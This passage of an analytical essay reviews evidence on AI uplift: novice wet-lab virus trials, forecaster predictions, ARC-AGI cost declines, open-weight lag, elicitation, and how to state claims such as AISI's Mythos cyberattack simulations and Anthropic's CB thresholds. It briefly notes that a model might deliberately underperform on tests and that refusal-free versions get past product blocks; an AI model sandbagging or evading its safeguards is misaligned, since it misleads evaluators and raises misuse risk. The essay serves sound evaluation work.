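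AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Recording only who finished would not have shown this difference.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, so different results for a few people could have reversed the comparison. If two more people in the AI group had completed them, the group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

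Hong and colleagues had planned for more successes than they saw. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the lower success rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill, AI made success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people succeeded at such a task without AI, the best estimate with AI would be about 14%, with an interval from roughly 7% to 26%.

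That interval is good evidence against a very large effect. A fivefold increase, or one as large as Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks, would be well outside it. The interval still includes a doubling, no effect and a modest harm. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main results were uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It also describes one task at a time, and someone making a virus would have to succeed at several.

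An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too small to settle whether AI helps novices. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

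The paper reports that, after a second attempt, four out of five participants with AI had succeeded and three out of five without it. The total without AI doesn't match the paper's own account, in which only one more person in the control group succeeded. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could have done without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. They recommend recording what happens at each step in detail, and splitting tasks into parts so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. Such records can help explain why people fail, as the step-by-step results from Hong and colleagues show. But they can't show how often people succeed, which a company also needs to know when deciding on its safeguards.

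### What forecasters had expected

Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before anyone knew the results, these forecasters estimated how many novices would complete the core tasks.

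| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone new to it. But they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, about 1.3 times, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

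After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result surprised most of the forecasters, but the change was small, perhaps because the question also covered accidents and other causes that don't involve novices with chatbots.

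The forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

### Why good answers didn't lead to finished work

One explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach in writing. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the work being done. But the results for individual tasks don't fit it well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practised technique, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help there. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where people first had to choose the right materials, a step that depends heavily on knowledge.

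The models were often wrong about those materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. In November, SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including on the choice of materials. The Los Alamos team had seen cruder mistakes in early tests with another version of ChatGPT, which repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

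Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although photographs can help a model diagnose problems. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, whereas AISI has allowed 50 million for a single attempt at a hacking puzzle. AISI's total also counts text that the agent rereads, however.

People who used the models more or uploaded more pictures weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that novices just needed to use AI more, though the estimates are imprecise. The amount of use doesn't show whether better questions would have helped, because someone can send hundreds of vague messages.

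The four-hour course may have been too short to teach people to ask good questions or notice errors. Nobody has tested this directly, since both groups took the same course. Participants with AI had eight weeks to practise, but between the second week and the eighth they became less convinced that the models were helping. Over the same period, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

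Model errors are the explanation with the most direct evidence, because researchers can read the wrong advice in the conversations. A skilled user might have caught some of those errors, so it is hard to separate the model's weakness from the user's. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, newer models could help novices more without the novices learning anything new. The 7% forecast for 2026 may then be too low, since the forecasters made it before this analysis appeared.

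### Whether trials understate what people could do

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR that trials like his may underestimate what people could achieve with the same models outside the study. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. Other companies and hobbyists may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial of that model will usually end before those tools exist.

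The trial's rules also held participants back by barring them from studying the subject between sessions, asking anyone for help or continuing after eight weeks. A determined person outside the trial could do all of these things, or find a partner with laboratory experience.

But the trial made several parts of the work easier than they would be in reality. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain. They divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, particularly assembling DNA. Participants had free use of the best models with the filters off, while most of the public would have had weaker models with stronger safeguards. Even under these conditions, about 95% of the people with AI didn't finish the core tasks.

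Righetti accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world, but he thinks the result points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. That seems right for ordinary novices using mid-2025 models, because the trial gave participants advantages that most novices wouldn't have. The trial is much weaker evidence about a group with patience, money and some expertise. Hong and colleagues say that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

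### Newer models and more skilled users

Most published trials with newer models have tested planning, which is quicker and safer to study than laboratory work. Planning trials are also older than laboratory trials. In 2023, RAND compared teams that planned a biological attack with and without language models, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a model before its release. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited people with limited scientific education to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked without the model, another worked with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists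 scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

The team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. For biology, it found no clear benefit, as in the laboratory trial, though the two studies tested different models and different kinds of work. The comparison between the first and second days could overstate the uplift, because people may improve a plan simply by spending another day on it, and no group revised its plans without the model.

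In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial that the AI company also ran with Nemesys Insights, this time to test its new model, Beam. Novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get from Kimi, but not how much either model adds to an internet search. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

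No published trial appears to have compared experts with and without AI in a physical laboratory. Experts already know how to handle the equipment and can notice wrong advice, so they may gain more than novices from the same model, even though they need less help. The exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this is true.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. These trials will be harder to run than novice trials because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the goal is something new. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money.

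Four new frontier models came out while the novice trial was running, so Righetti doesn't expect companies to run such a trial before every release. He proposes about two large trials a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes models with published weights.

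## Estimating when ordinary users will catch up

Large trials are slow, so companies also need a quicker way to estimate when the public will reach results that now take a laboratory's resources. A common rule of thumb is that what takes extreme effort now will take ordinary effort in a year or two.

Four changes could let ordinary users catch up. The price of a given level of ability may fall, developers may build an elicitation technique into their products, newer models may succeed without the technique, or open-weight models may reach the same level. These changes happen at different speeds and help different people. For example, a lower price doesn't help someone whose request is blocked by safeguards, but an open-weight model might.

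### One case from 2024 to 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The preview solved 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 57 million tokens per puzzle (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). GPT-4o had solved only 5%. The public couldn't use the preview at either setting.

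The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, and it did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and allowed it less compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

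At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. That score looked close to the preview's, but ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished first tended to be easier. In June, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed 60.8% for the high setting.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Open to the public |
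|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | No |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | No |
| June 2025 | Released o3, high setting | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| 2025 | Pang's scaffold | 77.1% | $2.56 | Yes, for people who can run the code |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | Yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | Yes, for a fee |
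| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | Yes |

The figures for Pang's scaffold come from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), and those for Gemini 3 Pro from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Public systems matched the cheaper preview run within eleven months and beat the expensive one within twelve. Opus 4.6 also cost less than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

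OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) puts the fall in cost at roughly 390-fold. That number depends on an assumed price for the preview, which OpenAI never sold. ARC Prize now prices the preview's tokens at the rate for a later product, o3-pro. Its June 2025 table listed the cheaper run at $200, compared with $26 now. At that earlier rate, the expensive run would cost about $34,000 per puzzle, and the fall would be nearly 3,000-fold.

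The price per token didn't fall. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168 per million output tokens, about twice the rate ARC Prize assumes for the preview. At $168 per million, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 tokens, less than 1/800 of the number the preview used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of the saving to less parallel sampling. The expensive run was a wasteful starting point, since it used 170 times more compute than the cheaper run and scored only 12 percentage points higher. The cost of scoring about 75% fell roughly fiftyfold between the cheaper run and Gemini 3 Pro.

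Companies may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's numbering of the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC-AGI data. Ordinary users may have to wait longer to catch up on a task that no company trains its models on.

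### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks over three years. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of the data, and Epoch AI is less sure that these will continue.

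Those prices are per token, so they can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but reported that GPT-5.2 reached a given level of quality at a lower cost on several agent tests because it needed fewer tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore estimated the full cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For a fixed score, this cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain. An average that gives more weight to the more precise trends is a factor of about 32,000 a year, mainly because of one early and very expensive model, o1. Without the score level that o1 distorts, this average drops to 27.

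If a result costs C today, a user is willing to pay B, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is:

log(C / B) / log r

A user who will pay $1 for a result that now costs $1,000 would wait 3.1 years if prices fell by a factor of 9 each year, 2.1 years at a factor of 27, 1.6 years at 73 and 1.0 year at 900. A hundredfold difference in the rate changes the wait only about threefold, so even a rough rate gives a usable estimate.

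The ARC-AGI case fell within this range. If prices fell 40-fold a year, a 390-fold drop would take about 19 months, and this one took less than 12. But these prices apply to developers who pay by the token. People who use a free app or pay a flat subscription benefit only when the company moves a stronger model into their plan or raises their limits.

### How techniques move into products

The delay between a technique's invention and its arrival in an ordinary product is harder to measure, and the evidence is mostly single cases. For example, researchers showed in 2022 that step-by-step prompting improved results, and OpenAI released its first models trained to reason this way two to three years later, in late 2024.

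Many users then ignored the feature. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that about 10% of free ChatGPT users had tried "thinking" mode. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported about 7%. Both figures came from OpenAI. Chollet and colleagues expect today's technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses.

Developers' own features can now matter more than an evaluator's scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups on a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

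GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. At the low reasoning setting, the features raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0% and almost halved the cost. A developer who just used the features OpenAI supplied would have got far better results than those from the standard setup. ARC Prize reports both results because the standard setup lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms.

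### How soon newer models do it by default

A scaffold's advantage can disappear quickly. In late 2025, ARC Prize verified a scaffold by Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its solutions to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. The scaffold raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. ARC Prize predicted that companies would eventually build such gains into their own systems.

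GPT-5.2 Thinking, released on 11 December, scored 52.9% without Poetiq's scaffold, at $1.90 per puzzle according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Gemini 3 Pro's own results had appeared in November, so a newer model nearly matched the scaffold within about a month.

Researchers then built a scaffold around GPT-5.2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that it scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. By the end of February, less than three months after GPT-5.2's release, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

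Progress can also be fast on more practical tasks. On a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5 percentage points a month, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test uses only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, so the exact rate is uncertain.

These are among the fastest cases, and they come from tests that developers watch closely. A benchmark's score can also rise quickly for years while one task in it stays unsolved.

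### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by taking a new open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In Epoch AI's broad index of abilities, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months, so open-weight models don't seem to be closing the gap.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI put it at about seven months for the furniture test in September and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. FutureSearch cites an American government estimate of eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A broad index may therefore underestimate the warning time for a particular danger.

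All these figures measure past delays. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a broad index. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month delay doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

The lag also starts when a closed model first reaches a score under test conditions. If a laboratory used a special scaffold and a huge budget to get its result, an open-weight model might take longer to match it in ordinary use.

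### Using elicitation to forecast later models

Evaluators could use extreme elicitation results as a forecast if ordinary users later get similar results. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments might be a cheap way to predict future abilities, but it describes this as an area of interest and does not test how accurate the predictions are.

The ARC-AGI results allow a rough check in hindsight. The o3 preview correctly indicated what public systems would do by the end of 2025, but the next public version of o3 fell 15 to 27 points short of it. Both ARC-AGI-2 scaffolds gave a good idea of what newer models would soon do. The sample is small, and it is favourable because many companies were trying to improve on the same puzzles.

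A better test would measure whether elicitation predicts which tasks later models will solve. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks in an ordinary setup, and a stronger setup solves 40 of them. If the next model solves 30 of those 40 in the ordinary setup but only 15 of the other 60, elicitation helped predict which tasks it would solve. If it solves about half of each group, elicitation didn't help.

Forecasts can also be based on compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer) to perform equally well. Evaluators could therefore approximate a model trained with ten times the compute by giving a current model 25 times its usual inference compute.

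The exchange rate between training compute and tokens is rough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 factors of ten rather than 1.4. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two factors of ten. The comparison also averages over different models, which may differ in more than their training compute.

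Extra tokens eventually stop helping, and how well they substitute for training depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released together. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. A forecast based on large token budgets may therefore underestimate what the next model will do on hard tasks.

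### Whether large abilities remain untapped

Ordinary users could also catch up suddenly if current models have large abilities that nobody has yet elicited. A single published technique might then give millions of people a new ability without a new model. Safety researchers disagree about how likely this is.

Those who expect models to have large untapped abilities point out that when GPT-3 came out, people didn't know most of what it could do. Companies now put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one. In three years, people will probably know how to get more from today's models, even if nobody can name the technique yet. On this view, when a test first shows that a model has reached a danger threshold, the model may already be well past it.

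Sceptics reply that companies already do much of this work during training. Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, rewards a model for finding better ways to use its abilities. The remaining gap on those tasks should therefore be modest, at least for a similar compute budget. One sceptic guesses that much larger budgets might bring results forward by six to twelve months, close to the delay in the o3 case.

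For work that is hard to score, sceptics propose setting a cautious upper limit by assuming that a model could do as well as it does on checkable tasks of similar difficulty. If it completes 80% of checkable programming tasks but only 30% of business tasks of similar difficulty, its untapped ability in business would be at most about 50 percentage points.

That limit could be too low if a model is naturally better at something like persuasion than at programming. It also doesn't cover a model that deliberately underperforms. And even where software can check the answers, the ARC-AGI scaffolds and OpenAI's features for Astra brought large gains.

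I find the sceptics' reply fairly convincing for tasks whose results can be checked, when people use the developer's own tools. I find it much less convincing for persuasion or planning research, where there is no reliable score to train against. Researchers could test the reply by applying today's best techniques to models that are 6, 12 and 18 months old. If the old models came close to the default scores of current ones, that would mean large abilities had gone untapped.

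### Where catching up fails

Ordinary users catch up with a fixed level of ability, while the best models keep improving. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The continuing gap matters most when people compete. If a company's defenders always have better models than its attackers, an attacker who reaches last year's level may gain little. But the level of ability a model needs to help someone make a known virus stays the same, so improvements in the best models don't put it out of reach.

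Safeguards can also stop users from catching up, or take away abilities they already had. The price trends don't include refusals. When a company blocks a subject in its products, lower prices, built-in techniques and newer models don't help the public with that subject unless someone gets past the block. For blocked subjects, evaluators should base their estimate mainly on when an open-weight model will reach the required level and how soon someone will publish a version without refusals.

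Hands-on skill takes practice, equipment and time, which cheaper tokens don't provide. Better advice from newer models may help novices like those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but they will still need all three. Evaluators can use trends in prices and model quality to estimate when good advice will be widely available, but they will need further trials to learn how many people can carry it out.

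## Stating and reading claims about dangerous and frontier abilities

Forecasts of when the public will catch up start from a claim that a model can do something. "Can" might mean that a company's engineers managed it once with a hundred million tokens, or that most subscribers could do it today. Evaluators can remove most of this ambiguity by stating who did what, and with what setup.

### What a complete claim contains

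A complete claim states who completed the task, what the task was, which version of the model they used, what access they had, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, what it cost, and how they checked that they had succeeded. Writing such a claim requires the following details.

| Item | What to state | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its date and its reasoning setting | Everything sold under the same name performs alike. |
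| Access | Who can use that version, and which safeguards were on | Subscribers get what the testers had. |
| Tools | The scaffold, the software and anything the model started with, such as access to a network | The model obtained these by itself. |
| Token budget | The limit per attempt, and whether the score was still rising at that limit | The model had reached the end of its ability. |
| Attempts | The number of attempts and successes, and whether one success was enough to pass | The model usually solves any task it has "solved". |
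| Feedback | What the model learned during the run about its answers | The model would have known by itself when to keep trying. |
| Operator skill | Who ran the test, and what they corrected | Anyone could have typed the same request. |
| Cost | Money and staff time per success | The result costs no more than a subscription. |
| Recognising success | How a person with no answer key would know that the result was right | One correct answer among twenty is as useful as one correct answer. |

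AISI's explanation of one of its time horizons is a good example of how to state such a claim. It estimates that, in its own setup with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its test. This specifies the model, token budget, success rate, difficulty and kind of task. No users took part, so the estimate doesn't show what users could do.

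Readers can easily overlook how many attempts a model was given. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI reports results on its own simulated networks as pass@16, which means a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time.

### Two opposite mistakes

A model's ability is different from the results users get with it, but some readers treat the two as the same. They may learn that testers got a model to break into a network and conclude that anyone with the app could do it, or learn that novices failed at a task with a model's help and conclude that the model lacks the ability.

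To keep them apart, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If H, A and HA are the three scores, then:

uplift ratio = HA / H

synergy ratio = HA / max(H, A)

A synergy ratio above 1 means that people and the model together do better than either does alone. On the pathogen test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with AI, while the average model scored 41.1% by itself. AI quadrupled the novices' scores (an uplift ratio of about 4.0), but the novices added almost nothing to what the model could do without them (a synergy ratio of about 1.0).

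On the same study's molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as high as the model alone, so anyone who used one score to estimate the other would be far off.

The second mistake is especially tempting when a trial finds no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would worry them, then test whether the data rule it out. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, is reassuring if the smallest worrying uplift is fivefold, but not if it is double.

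Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase in the success rate as their example of a limit, which may be too high when many people could try. A model that raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.4% would stay under that limit but add 30 successes over 10,000 attempts.

An absence of visible harm is also weak evidence about ability. Epoch AI describes sceptics who argued that GPT-5.5 equalled Claude Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. The lack of a catastrophe reflects what people have so far done with GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and a capable group may not have tried to cause harm yet.

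### Mythos Preview and the simulated networks

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, included hacking puzzles and longer simulated attacks. The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, using up to 50 million tokens per run. It completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. These results show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%.

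AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Because the simulated networks were easy targets, AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI was equally careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system. AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network around that equipment.

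A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Taken alone, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally able versions would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. Other tests make a real improvement much more likely. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the later version, which Anthropic's partners received, much stronger than the early one.

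The early and later versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, which caused part of a public argument. People who said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were often looking at results from the early version, and they were right about that version. Epoch AI puts the later version about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

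The later results led to the headline The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, which goes on to name Britain's AI safety agency as their source. The headline is accurate, and the article under it gives the success rates, but "all" refers to two simulations. Written out in full, the claim would be:

Testers at AISI told a later version of Claude Mythos Preview to attack two small simulated networks. The model worked without human help and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed a 32-step attack on an office network in 6 of 10 attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. It could see from the networks' responses whether a step had worked. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended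 network, or what someone without security training would achieve with it. Only about 50 companies had access to Mythos Preview at the time.

Neither of AISI's posts on Mythos Preview gives the cost, which could change what the result means in practice. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW also tested the model and found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often worked as well or better for less money.

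Spending also complicates claims about how many software flaws Mythos Preview found. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's programme for these partners included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting known flaws, but that its advantage in finding new ones on a fixed budget is uncertain.

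### A decision about biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes how the company applied two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, but decided that it had not reached CB-2.

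The evidence came partly from the model working alone and partly from people working with it.

| Evidence | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | The model | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model | 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts |
| Expert exercises on weapons scenarios | Specialists with the model | Biologists gave a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and no expert gave a 4 |
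| The same kind of exercise with Anthropic's science fellows | Scientists with the model | Plans that were only marginally feasible |
| Exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' |

Working alone, the model scored more than two and a half times as high as the experts on the virology test. But people who worked with it found that it rarely produced new ideas, gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 mainly because of these weaknesses.

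In the crop exercise, the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, so the model may have made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so nobody can calculate the uplift.

A forum post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the decision but criticises the evidence for it. It points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemistry. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

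The review's other concern is weak elicitation. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, relevant to CB-2, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth at most $50. Its human competitors could spend two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the review's estimate of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers ask Anthropic to allow more tokens or show how the score changes with the token budget.

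Stated in full, Anthropic's conclusion would be that a small number of specialists, mostly using an earlier helpful-only version, found that the model saved them time but couldn't substitute for a world-leading expert. This is weaker than a claim that the model can't help anyone develop a new weapon. It also doesn't describe what a subscriber could get from Fable 5.1, which blocks much of this work.

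The system card is inconsistent about which model version Anthropic tested. Its summary attributes all the evaluations to the final version of Mythos 5.1. According to the detailed section, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for the exercises with people and for several of the automated scores relevant to CB-1, because refusals would have lowered the results. Using that version was sensible, but someone who read only the summary would wrongly think that Anthropic tested only the final one.

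A claim that a model is below a threshold should also date the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so two statements that a model is "below CB-2" may refer to different limits.

In November, Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes its graders' estimate that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports expert teams wrote with it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. He agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what number would have put it above, and he doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Without a stated limit, outsiders can see that the models are improving but can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

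### Proofs from models that nobody can buy

In late 2026, AI companies announced mathematical proofs found by internal models that the public couldn't use. A proof is very strong evidence of ability. If a computer has checked every step and the formal statement matches the original problem, one proof is enough to show that the model could solve it, even without an answer key and regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

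A benchmark score measures how often a model succeeds. The six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath, all on sale by March, averaged 62.5% with one long run per problem. This gives a buyer some idea of how those models will do on similar problems. It can't show whether they could prove something no human has proved, because every problem in the test already has a known answer.

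A buyer can't work out a model's success rate from an announced proof. Suppose a company sets an internal model to work on 400 open problems, the model proves 4 of them, and the company announces only those 4. A mathematician who used the same model on one of the 400, picked at random, would have a 1% chance of getting a proof. The mathematician's own problem might be easier or harder than those 400, and the model sold by subscription may be weaker.

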